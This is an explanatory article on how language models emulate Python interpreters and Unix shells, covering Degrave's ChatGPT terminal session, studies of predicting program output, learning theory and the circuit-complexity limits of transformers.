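# How language models emulate Python interpreters and Unix shells, and what this shows about what they infer from text

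## What it means for a language model to emulate a program

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are short strings, such as a common word, a piece of a longer word, a digit or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model predicts again. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Part of that text is code, and a smaller part is what computers printed when people ran code.

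A model trained like this can often emulate a program, which means producing the text the program would output without running it. Many chatbots can now also send code to a real computer and copy back the result, but this isn't emulation because the program actually runs.

An interpreter is a program that reads source code and runs it statement by statement. Python has one, which people often use by typing one line at a time. The user typed the lines below that begin with `>>>`, and the interpreter printed the last line.

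```
>>> x = 4
>>> x = x * 3
>>> print(x + 1)
13
```

The user never typed the number 13. The interpreter got it by storing 4 under the name x, replacing it with 12, and adding 1. Program state is everything that determines what a running program does next. In this example, the state is little more than the value of x and the current line.

A shell does a similar job for a whole computer. It takes typed commands, runs them and prints their results. The usual shell on Linux is bash.

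```
$ echo "milk" > list.txt
$ echo "eggs" >> list.txt
$ wc -l list.txt
2 list.txt
```

The first command writes a line to a new file, the second appends another line, and the third counts the lines. The state now includes the files on the disk and the working directory, the folder in which the commands take effect. If the user had typed `>` instead of `>>` in the second command, the shell would have overwritten the file and the count would have been 1, but the transcript would have looked almost the same. A model that had learned only what such transcripts look like could still put a small number before the file name, but a model must apply the rule that `>>` appends to get the number right every time.

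Every piece of text has a generator, the procedure that produced it. For the Python session, the generator is the interpreter applied to the three typed lines. Text also has surface statistics, regularities in how it looks that a model can learn without learning the procedure. The central question about emulation is whether a model that prints the right output has inferred something like the generator or has learned only these regularities. The answer may differ between commands.

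### Outputs, traces and sessions

Researchers and users ask models to emulate programs in three different tasks. In output prediction, the model gets a program and an input and must give the final output. In trace prediction, it writes an execution trace, which lists each line executed and the state after it. For the Python session above, the trace would show x = 4, then x = 12, then the printed 13.

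Traces are longer than direct answers, but each step is small and the model can read back the steps it has already written. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a function that counts how many steps a number needs to reach 1 under the Collatz rule (halve an even number; triple an odd one and add 1). When asked directly for the count from 3038, a language model gives a plausible but wrong answer. Training a model to write out the intermediate states generally helps, though on very long runs the trace becomes impractical and can contain errors.

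In an interactive session, commands arrive one at a time, and each reply has to be consistent with all the earlier ones. The user never describes most of the machine's state, such as which files exist or which programs are installed, so the model has to invent it.

### Degrave's Linux terminal

A session of this kind made the subject widely known in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jonas Degrave, a research scientist at DeepMind, described it on engraved.blog and credited the trick to Frederic Besse. Before typing commands, Degrave told ChatGPT, "I want you to act as a Linux terminal." He told it to reply only with terminal output and said he would put plain English instructions in curly brackets.

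ChatGPT listed the contents of a home directory. At Degrave's request, it made a file of jokes and displayed them when he opened the file. It gave the right result for a small Python program and printed the first ten prime numbers. When Degrave checked, the imagined machine had no graphics processor, but it did have an internet connection. He visited made-up websites in a text-only browser and eventually reached a made-up copy of ChatGPT's own site, where a chatbot named Assistant answered his questions.

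Willison (2022) shared the post *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* with his readers and called the results "surprisingly realistic". Reporters repeated the experiment for Ars Technica's *No Linux?* (2022). They installed pretend packages, connected to a pretend text adventure and fought a troll, and ChatGPT correctly tracked the hit points. mathspp's *running python inside chatgpt* describes an interactive Python session with the same chatbot, which was mostly correct but made some mistakes.

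ChatGPT had no disk to store any of this on. As Ars Technica explained, the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model with each new command, so a file "exists" only while the lines that created it remain in that text. A replay of Degrave's commands in the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building on language models, unintentionally demonstrates this dependence on the text. LangChain's *ChatGPT Clone* sent an OpenAI model only the last two exchanges along with each new command. From the fourth command on, the text no longer included the instruction to act as a terminal, but the model kept acting as one based on the two exchanges it still had.

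Only some of the output in a session like this has a right answer. Where the typed text determines the output, anyone can run the same commands on a real machine and compare. One program in the replay multiplies 6 by 5, adds 3, and prints the result directly after "Result:". A real interpreter prints "Result:33", but the model printed "Result: 33". It got the arithmetic right but added a space that people usually put there and the code does not produce. Another command builds and runs a Docker container (a program packaged with the system files it needs) whose script should print a greeting. The script has an unclosed quotation mark, which a real shell reports as a syntax error, but the model printed "Hello from Docker".

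ChatGPT's list of primes is less impressive than it looks. The program tests every number below 59,049, collects the primes and then discards all but the first ten. This took 30 seconds on Degrave's own machine and about 10 in ChatGPT, which is evidence that ChatGPT did not carry out the program's steps. It did have to recognise that the code prints the first ten primes, but that list is among the most familiar in programming, so ChatGPT could have recalled it.

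Other outputs describe a machine that doesn't exist, so they can't be right or wrong. In Degrave's session, the emulated machine had no graphics processor, while in LangChain's replay it had an Nvidia GeForce card, with a driver version and a clock set to May 2021. A user can only check whether later replies in the same session are consistent with earlier ones.

Claims about the outside world fall in between, since the things they describe exist but the model has no access to them. When the replay included a command to send three test signals to bbc.com, the model output a time of exactly 14.945 milliseconds for each and a correctly computed standard deviation of zero, although real network times vary. In Degrave's session, the model gave the version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as 1.12.1. That is a real version from August 2022, but Degrave understood the training data to end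 in September 2021. The data probably included some later text, or else the model extrapolated from earlier version numbers, but there is no way to tell which from the session alone.

### Earlier experiments

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever had already run more careful tests than Degrave's. They trained a small neural network only to predict the output of programs. The network was an LSTM, an older design with a fixed amount of memory, and it read its input one character at a time. They generated random programs in Python syntax from arithmetic, variable assignments, if-statements and simple loops. Each program ended with a command to print one whole number. A typical program sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. They gave the network only programs and their outputs, and never told it that "+" means addition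 or that 7 follows 6.

With the best training schedule, which mixed easy programs with hard ones, the network reached 99% accuracy at adding two nine-digit numbers. This was measured with teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier digits before it predicts each new one, and the authors expected lower scores without it. The network trained on that schedule did worse on full programs. It gave 5229 for 5997 − 738 (the answer is 5259) and 49626 for 16 × 3071 (the answer is 49136). Both answers have the right length and the right first and last digits, but some middle digits are wrong. A rough estimate of size combined with some last-digit arithmetic would produce mistakes like these.

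Zaremba and Sutskever argued that a network must use the real procedure to predict a program's output perfectly, but can predict it imperfectly in many simpler ways. It could add numbers digit by digit without carrying, which gives the right answer whenever no carry is needed. It could also memorise all the sums of two-digit numbers and combine them to add longer numbers. They did not know how close their network's method was to true addition, and they could not find out from the test scores because the test programs came from the same distribution as the training programs.

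In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked the same question of large models that had not been trained for the task. Their largest had 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave it short Python functions written for entry-level programmers and asked what each would return for a given input. They varied whether the prompt contained the code, an English description, examples of the function's inputs and outputs, or some combination of these.

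| What the prompt contained | Right on one test input | Right on both of two test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Description | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| Examples | 27.2% | 10.2% |
| Code and description | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| Code and examples | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Description and examples | 28.6% | 12.8% |
| All three | 24.6% | 9.8% |

(Prompts with examples included two in the first test and one in the second.) The examples helped far more than the code, even though only the code fully determines the answer. Adding the code to the examples raised the score by 1.6 points. Austin and colleagues concluded that the model was in some sense not really reading the code. The second column supports this conclusion. A model that correctly worked through a function for one input should usually manage another, but with code alone the score fell by about half when both answers had to be right. Further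 training on a few thousand execution examples raised the code-only score on one input to only 20.8%.

The same model could write working solutions to 59.6% of such problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed the tests. So in 2021 a model could be much better at writing code than at predicting what code does. These numbers are long out of date. In October 2024, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues listed a score of 82% for GPT-4 on CruxEval, another collection of short Python functions, when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

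### Where program output occurs in training text

Whether a model could learn emulation from web text depends on what the text contains. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs.

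Real training text contains both code and its output, because people constantly publish them together. Manuals and tutorials show sample sessions much like the two above. On question-and-answer sites, people paste the command they ran and the error they got. Ars Technica named manual pages, forum posts and logged shell output as the likely sources of ChatGPT's ability to imitate Linux, but it was inferring this, because OpenAI had not published the training data. The model that Austin and colleagues tested was trained on web pages that mixed code with other text, but not on a collection of source files. Those pages made up 18.7 billion of its 2.81 trillion training tokens, or about 0.7%.

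The best-documented source of code paired with its output is the Jupyter notebook, a file format popular with data scientists that mixes text, code and results. Each block of code sits in the file next to a field holding the output it produced (*Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*, 2024). BigCode, an open collaboration that publishes how it builds its training data, converted about 1.05 million Python notebooks into sequences of text, code and output, with a special marker wherever a block printed nothing (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, *StarCoder*, 2023). After filtering and the removal of near-duplicates, 668,743 remained, a little under 0.8% of the training data. For the successor model, BigCode had 4.6 million (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). *OpenCoder* (2024) kept the version of its notebooks that includes execution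 results and dropped the plain-script version as redundant.

These records are incomplete and sometimes misleading, and there are few of them compared with the amount of code in training sets. When Li and colleagues merged neighbouring code blocks, they kept only the last block's output, so code that should have printed several things is followed by only one of them. They also shortened long comments in GitHub discussions by removing the middle, which is where pasted logs tend to be. Lozhkov and colleagues added 580,000 notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle that had no outputs. Most code in training sets is in ordinary source files, which don't show its output.

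### Emulation picked up and emulation trained on purpose

Zaremba and Sutskever trained their network only on programs and their outputs. The 137-billion-parameter model was trained on web text, so any skill it had at predicting output was a by-product. Results from the two kinds of training bear on different claims. Good emulation after training on web text alone is evidence about what next-token prediction extracts from text that nobody arranged to teach emulation. If a model is instead trained on recorded runs, as code world models are, good emulation shows what a network can learn when the training text includes the program states it would otherwise have to work out.

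Training a model on program traces can make it much better at emulating programs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, to predict the complete program state after one more line of code. It was right 10.6% of the time, and 96.3% of the time after they trained it on traces from about 300,000 Python functions. Readers can look up whether a model from an open project such as StarCoder had this kind of training, but the makers of most leading models do not publish their data. When one of those models emulates a program well, outsiders often cannot tell whether it learned the skill from web text or from training specifically on that task.

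## Why learning to predict outputs might mean inferring the program

Developers score a model with log loss whether it learns from web text or from recorded program runs. The loss is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is one half, and 2 bits when p is one quarter, and it rises without limit as p approaches 0. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model emulates an interpreter or how else it arrives at its probabilities, so any argument that good prediction requires inferring the program has to start from these numbers.

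When a predictor is unsure what comes next, it gets the lowest average loss by giving the true probability of each possibility. Its losses over a text add up to log2(1/P), where P is the probability it gave to the whole text. A compression program using its predictions could store the text in about that many bits, so better predictions allow better compression.

### The ideal predictor

Suppose a predictor has a list of candidate generators, and each candidate g has a starting weight w(g), the probability that g is the true generator before any text arrives. The ideal predictor doesn't pick one candidate. It averages all their predictions, and after each token it raises the weight of the candidates that predicted the token well:

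```
P(next) = sum over all g of  w(g) × P_g(next)

new w(g) = w(g) × P_g(token that came) / P(token that came)
```

*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) gives this rule, with an integral in place of the sum, as the predictor that minimises the training loss when each training sequence comes from a newly drawn generator.

For example, suppose a program takes four different letters and prints them in some order. The predictor initially gives 98% weight to a random order, 1% to alphabetical order and 1% to reversal. The first input is "sold" and the output is "dlos". Alphabetical order and reversal would both always produce that output, while a random order would produce it one time in 24, so the weights change to about 67%, 16% and 16%. The next input, "gale", gives "elag", which rules out alphabetical order and raises the weight on reversal to about 85%. A third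 reversed word raises it to about 99%.

By then the predictor's total loss is about 6.6 bits, and it will never exceed 6.65 however many reversed words follow. In general, the ideal predictor's total loss exceeds the true generator's by at most log2(1/w), where w is the true generator's starting weight. So if the right program is on the list, the ideal predictor will eventually predict almost as well as that program.

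Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich approximated this predictor by training a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of artificial data. A new random generator produced each sequence. Each generator was a network of 8 to 32 numbers that update one another by randomly drawn rules and emit one byte per step. No generator was used twice, so the model could not lower its loss by memorising one. They then froze the parameters and gave the model real data. On Wikipedia text in six languages, none of which it had seen, its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. On source code it averaged 1.54 bits per byte, against 2.40 for the standard compression program gzip.

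The sequences of 0s and 1s in their tests are closer to program output, because a short program generates each one exactly. Guessing at random gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol, and knowing the program gives a loss of 0.

| Sequence | How it is generated | Bits per symbol after a million symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin–Shapiro | From the binary digits of each position | 0.04 |
| Kolakoski | Each term describes the length of a run in the same sequence | 0.13 |
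| Primes | 1 at prime positions, 0 elsewhere | 0.28 |
| Pi | The binary digits of pi | 1.00 |

The Rudin–Shapiro result is hard to explain without something like the rule, because the correlation between symbols is zero at every distance. The result for primes is weaker evidence that the model inferred a rule. A predictor based only on how primes thin out would have a loss of 0.37 bits. Excluding even numbers above 2 would lower that to about 0.30, and excluding multiples of 3 as well would lower it to about 0.25. The model's loss of 0.28 falls between the last two figures, so a couple of shortcuts could account for it without any general test for primes.

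A predictor's inferences depend on the programs it considers as well as on the evidence. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich say that nothing in a prefix of pi reveals the rule, which is true for their model but not for every ideal predictor. If a predictor gave a program for pi's binary digits a starting weight of 1 in 2^1000, the program's weight relative to coin-flipping would double with every digit, and the program would overtake coin-flipping after about 1,000 digits. Their model failed either because nothing in its training favored such programs or because it could not do the calculation.

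### When a rule is worth storing

A language model doesn't start with a list of programs. Training has to build any rule it uses into its parameters, which takes up room that could hold something else. The minimum description length principle weighs this cost against the benefit. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it, the best explanation of some data is the model H that minimises

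```
(bits needed to describe H) + (bits needed to describe the data using H)
```

The data term is the log loss described earlier. For the four-letter program, a predictor that assumes only that the output is some ordering of the input letters has a loss of log2(24), or about 4.58 bits, per example. A predictor with the reversal rule has zero loss. If the rule takes 200 bits to store, the total reduction in loss exceeds its storage size after 44 examples.

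Partial rules complicate this. Suppose that 60 bits are enough to store the fact that the last letter printed is the first letter of the input. That leaves six possible orderings, or about 2.58 bits per example. The total costs in bits are then:

| Examples | No rule | Last letter only | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 112 | 200 |
| 40 | 183 | 163 | 200 |
| 100 | 458 | 318 | 200 |

With 31 to 54 examples, this argument favours the shortcut, and with 55 or more it favours the full rule. So it favours the true program only when there is enough data.

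A model that emulates an interpreter gains more from storing the interpreter's rules than from storing any particular program. In a Python session, the program is already in the text, but the model has to store what `*` and `print` do, and this saves bits in every session that uses them. A rule for a rare option of a rare shell command may never save enough bits to justify storing it. We would therefore expect a model trained on web text to have something like real rules for common operations and cruder heuristics for unusual ones.

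This argument has two gaps. Log loss doesn't include the size of the rules the model stores, and training doesn't search all possible rules for the lowest total. It makes many small adjustments to the parameters and may never reach that minimum. The formula also leaves out running time. A very short rule can still take too long to apply, especially for a network that does a fixed amount of computation before each token.

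Finzi and colleagues account for running time by considering only programs that finish within a time limit. This limit can change the result completely. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a small secret number, the seed, into a long string of random-looking digits. With unlimited computing time, the best description of the string is the generator and its seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if cryptographically secure generators exist, their output is almost pure noise to a predictor with realistic time limits, with next to nothing to learn.

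They also tested this with cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, setting each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict the result under rule 15, improved slowly under rule 54, and made no progress under rule 30. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that produced the data does not determine how much a model learns from it.

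In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct models did better, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and they had to store much less structure than before. Finzi and colleagues think these models had found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly, though they inferred this from the loss and the model's estimated size. If so, a model without enough computing power to run a program may learn a description of the program's output that is more complicated than the program itself.

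### Simulators and predictors

AI safety researchers made a similar argument less formally. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a model trained only to predict text is best thought of as a simulator. Log loss pushes such a model towards learning the rule by which the training text continues, and generating text token by token applies that rule repeatedly.

janus separated the simulator from the things it simulates, which the post calls simulacra. The comparison is with physics, where the laws are the same everywhere but the objects that obey them differ. In Degrave's session, the model is the simulator, and the terminal and the Assistant chatbot he found inside it are both simulacra. This distinction affects how to read a failure, because a wrong answer from one simulacrum doesn't show that the model could not produce the right one from a different prompt.

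It is also unclear which generator a model would infer, because published terminal sessions depend on both the shell and the person who chose what to paste. Tutorials mostly show commands that worked. When the model in LangChain's replay ignored an unclosed quotation mark and printed the greeting, it got bash wrong, but it may have been making a reasonable prediction of what an online tutorial would show.

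The post makes strong claims about the training objective, including that it directly encourages models to reverse-engineer the "physics" of their training text. But janus added that the text usually leaves out much of what determined its continuation, and that many different laws may fit the training data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. The second caveat applies to program output, where a shortcut can give the same output as the true rule on every training example.

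The post claims that the state of the simulated world is the text itself, and that the model has learned how one state of the text leads to the next. Readers have often taken it to make the stronger claim that the model represents the physical process behind the text and steps that process forward, a mistake that one reply in the comments tries to correct. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) comes closer to the stronger claim. Its "simulator hypothesis" is that a text predictor will simulate the causal processes that produced the text if training optimises it strongly enough.

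For a Python session, the reading in the comment requires only that the model turn the session so far into the next line, which a lookup table could do. Bereska and Gavves's version would require something inside the model that works like the interpreter, such as a value for x that changes when the code changes it. Good output supports their version only if nothing simpler could have produced it. Rohin Shah, another commenter on the post, defended the simulator idea as a way to predict what a model will write, without any claim about its internal workings. He suggested asking what real process most likely produced the text so far and what that process would write next. He limited this advice to models not further trained as assistants, and noted that it fails when the real process can do something the model can't, such as factoring a very large number.

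Oliver Habryka, who thought the post's central thesis was wrong, pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short string that is easy to compute but, if the function is good, infeasible to turn back into the text. Anyone can produce such a page by choosing the texts first and computing their hashes. A model reading from left to right gets each hash first, so it would have to break the hash function to predict the text that follows. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task can require more ability than the people who wrote the text had.

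In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter accepts that conclusion but disputes the argument for it. The commenter says that what a loss function rewards tells you very little about what the trained system will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, and the reward for success is large, but no one learns how. A system with limited resources will use them where they reduce its errors most, and reversing a hash is a poor use of them. Yudkowsky answered that he had only been rebutting the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

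Finzi and colleagues applied four steps of rule 30 to a row of 32 cells and trained models to predict the result from the starting row with some of its cells hidden. To predict well, a model has to work out the hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never has to do. The models learned to do this when only a few cells were hidden, apparently by considering every possible combination and discarding those that did not fit. The computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. So training can produce an ability that the generator lacks, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, but the reply is right that the objective alone is not enough to predict when it will.

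The code and its input usually come before the output, so the model can work forward from them. With a hash function, for example, it has to compute the hash, which is easier than reversing it. Prediction is harder when the text omits something the output depends on, such as a random seed or the contents of a file. Then the best a predictor can usually do is spread its probability over the possible outputs.

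### Producing valid text without identifying its source

A model that keeps producing valid transcripts hasn't necessarily worked out the rules behind them. A result in learning theory shows this using a game that Mark Gold introduced in 1967. An opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning any set of strings, from a known list that may be infinite. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, eventually including every one. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even for simple families of languages.

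In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) used the same game with a different goal. The learner only has to reach a point after which every string it produces is new and belongs to the language. They proved that one learner can do this for every list of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Their example with whole numbers shows why the tasks differ. Each language is a sequence of evenly spaced numbers that runs either upwards from a first number or endlessly in both directions. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "every number from 0 up", then reveals −1 and continues until the learner guesses "every number from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. The true language is all the whole numbers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. Producing valid numbers is easier. If the learner has seen 10 and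 16, then 22, 28 and 34 must also be in the sequence, whatever its step and wherever it starts.

If the true step is 2, though, this learner produces only a third of the numbers above 16. Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn that their general method has the same weakness and may draw its output from an ever narrower part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a method that always covers at least a fixed share of the language. But they also proved that a learner that guesses a language and generates from it may have to keep switching between broad and narrow guesses forever. Neither result describes a real language model directly. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) points out that the original game lets the learner keep every string it has seen, which neither people nor language models do.

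This result matters most for emulation when the model chooses the commands itself. A model asked to write a convincing Python session can stick to commands whose output it can predict reliably, as the learner above stuck to every third number. Even a long, flawless session of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned Python's rules.

When the user chooses the commands, the model can't limit itself to familiar cases. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts, but their main theorem there assumes that every prompt has arbitrarily long valid continuations in every language on the list, whereas a fixed program with a fixed input has one correct output. This leaves less room for error, but it also helps the learner. In Gold's game, a learner may never discover that its guess is too broad, because no revealed string contradicts it. With program outputs, any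 wrong rule gives a wrong answer for some input, and the learner can reject the rule once it sees the correct output for that input. If the learner can run every candidate program and all of them finish, it can guess the first one that agrees with every example so far, and it will eventually settle on one that is always right. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) describes how evidence eventually rules out each of such a learner's wrong hypotheses but never confirms the right one.

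The condition that the programs finish is important. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to learn every computable function, including those whose programs run forever on some inputs. Learning becomes possible with a limit on the programs' complexity or with rough information about how long they run.

A learner that always predicts the right output hasn't necessarily found the program. Two sorting programs can use entirely different steps and print the same list. No number of outputs will tell them apart, but records of their steps can. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes a result by Peng and colleagues for several kinds of abstract machine. If each example includes the full sequence of states the machine went through, a learner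 can eventually recover the machine. Charikar and colleagues show that a learner can identify the language when each symbol is followed by a suitably chosen label, which is much less information than the full sequence of states. Three different labels are enough for strings of 0s and 1s. These theorems give a reason to expect more from training on execution traces than from training on outputs, though they don't guarantee that a neural network will learn what an ideal learner could.

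### Four things a model might have learned

A model that prints the right output could have memorized cases or learned a collection of shortcuts, a general rule for the output, or a step-by-step procedure. The following program, which adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, shows how these differ.

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    total = total + i
print(total)
```

| What the model has learned | How it gets the output |
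|---|---|
| Stored cases | It recalls that n = 100 gives 5050, a famous sum |
| A collection of shortcuts | It estimates the size as half of n squared and gets the last digit from a pattern that repeats every 20 values of n |
| A general rule for the output | It calculates n × (n + 1) / 2 |
| A step-by-step procedure | It keeps a running total: 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on |

We can tell whether a model relies on stored cases or shortcuts by testing it on unfamiliar inputs. For n = 137, the correct answer is 9453. A model with only stored cases would have no answer to recall, while a model with these shortcuts would print a number near 9400 that ends in 3. A test that only counts exact answers would mark both wrong, so we also have to look at the errors. The wrong answers from Zaremba and Sutskever's network look like they came from shortcuts.

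To tell whether a model has learned a general rule or shortcuts, a tester needs inputs for which the two give different outputs. A large n would work here, because the estimate and the last digit do not determine the middle digits. Test programs that resemble the training programs, as Zaremba and Sutskever's did, can't show which the model has learned.

Outputs from this program can't show whether a model uses the formula or follows the code line by line, because both give the right answer for every n. Asking for the running total doesn't settle it either, since the formula gives the total at any step. A better test is to change the program, for example so that it skips every number containing a 7. The formula no longer works, but a model that follows the code line by line needs only one extra check per loop. Another test is to change one of the running totals, either in steps the model has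 written out or in its internal activity, and see whether the final answer changes by the same amount. If it does, the model was using that total to get its answer.

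## Answering in one pass and working through the steps in writing

An interpreter takes as many steps as a loop requires, but a language model takes a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token, however long the loop is. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and the way information moves through a transformer limits which programs it can follow without writing out intermediate steps.

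### From source code to the next token

A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. It then revises all the lists in a series of layers. A large model has dozens of layers and applies all of them to every input. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds up information from them in those proportions. The second, a small network, transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

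In the session that sets x to 4, multiplies it by 3 and prints x + 1, the last line depends on x being 12, a number that doesn't appear in the text. Attention could fetch the 12 from the line above only if an earlier layer had already calculated it there, after fetching the 4 from the first line. So each calculation that depends on the previous result needs a later layer, and a long enough chain of them uses up all the layers.

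The model can't get around its fixed number of layers by starting a calculation at one token and continuing it at the next. A later position can use what layer 20 computed at an earlier position only from layer 21 upwards. The only new result that enters at the bottom layer is the token the model has just written. Software usually stores the numbers computed at earlier positions to save time, but it could recompute them from the text, so they give the model no memory beyond the text.

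In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) partly blamed answering in one pass for early models' poor results at predicting program output, because it prevents a model from spending more computation on a harder program. They also noted that a transformer's total computation grows with the square of the text's length, so it can't perfectly simulate a procedure whose running time grows faster than that. But they doubted that this limit matters much in practice, since a large model might memorise the answers for all inputs up to some size.

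### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists make the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.)

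Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it writes no intermediate steps. The proofs allow the precision of the model's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the precision is fixed, such a transformer can't even decide whether most of the input bits are 1 when the input is long enough.

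TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting long lists of digits, so this theorem doesn't explain why a transformer gets a long addition wrong in one pass. Parameters that would get it right exist, but training didn't produce them.

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is keeping track of five items while a program rearranges them:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, e, d
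a, b, c, d, e = c, a, b, d, e
print(a, b, c, d, e)
```

This prints 3 2 1 5 4. Anyone with a pencil could follow thousands of such lines, because the five items have only 120 possible orders. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes problems of this kind as easy for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, but difficult for computations of fixed depth. The order of the lines matters, so a model can't find the result by counting how often each rearrangement occurs. Theorists know of fixed-depth circuits that work for any number of lines with four items or fewer, but not with five.

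A circuit can track five items through a program of rearrangements if its depth can grow with the program's length. It can combine neighbouring lines in pairs, so that 128 rearrangements become 64, then 32, and a single one after seven rounds. Doubling the program's length adds one round. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows this way and each gate has at most two inputs. Tracking five items is one of the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that a fixed-depth solution to it would give one for every other problem in the class. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five items in one pass for programs of every length.

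The theorem is about solving the task at every length, so it doesn't explain why a large model fails on a short program. Seven rounds are enough for 128 lines, and large models have many more than seven layers. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a transformer that solves a related task in this way, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

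### Whether the assumption still holds

Nobody had proved that TC0 and NC1 are different when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026. They listed it as an open question whether TC0 contains even every problem solvable in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls the claim that TC0 and NC1 differ a widely believed conjecture. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) still assumes this claim to show that a transformer can't follow a chain of links to its end in one pass when the input contains two such chains.

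AI systems settled many famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the best-known results don't settle whether TC0 equals NC1. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results up to October 7, includes a proof that random choices don't help programs with very little memory, but it lists nothing on TC0 and NC1. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month concerns how long it takes to solve certain logical formulas, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's November proof that VP ≠ VNP is a lower bound for circuits that add and multiply. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow writes that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY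 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more hopeful a day later, after further lower bounds had appeared, and expected a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous such separation, soon.

The assumption therefore stands, though the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reminder that a conjecture researchers have built on for decades can turn out to be false. A 2024 proof cited in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* establishes a limit that doesn't depend on the assumption. It shows that transformers with L layers are strictly weaker than those with L + 1 at composing functions, where the output of each function is the input to the next. The proof applies to models that, like chatbots, can attend only to earlier tokens.

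### What writing the steps adds

When a model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes a token and enters the bottom layer again. The model can then use all its layers for the next step. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, depending on how many steps the model may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta combine their results with those of others:

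| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything computable in a time proportional to n, and nothing that needs much more than n² |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

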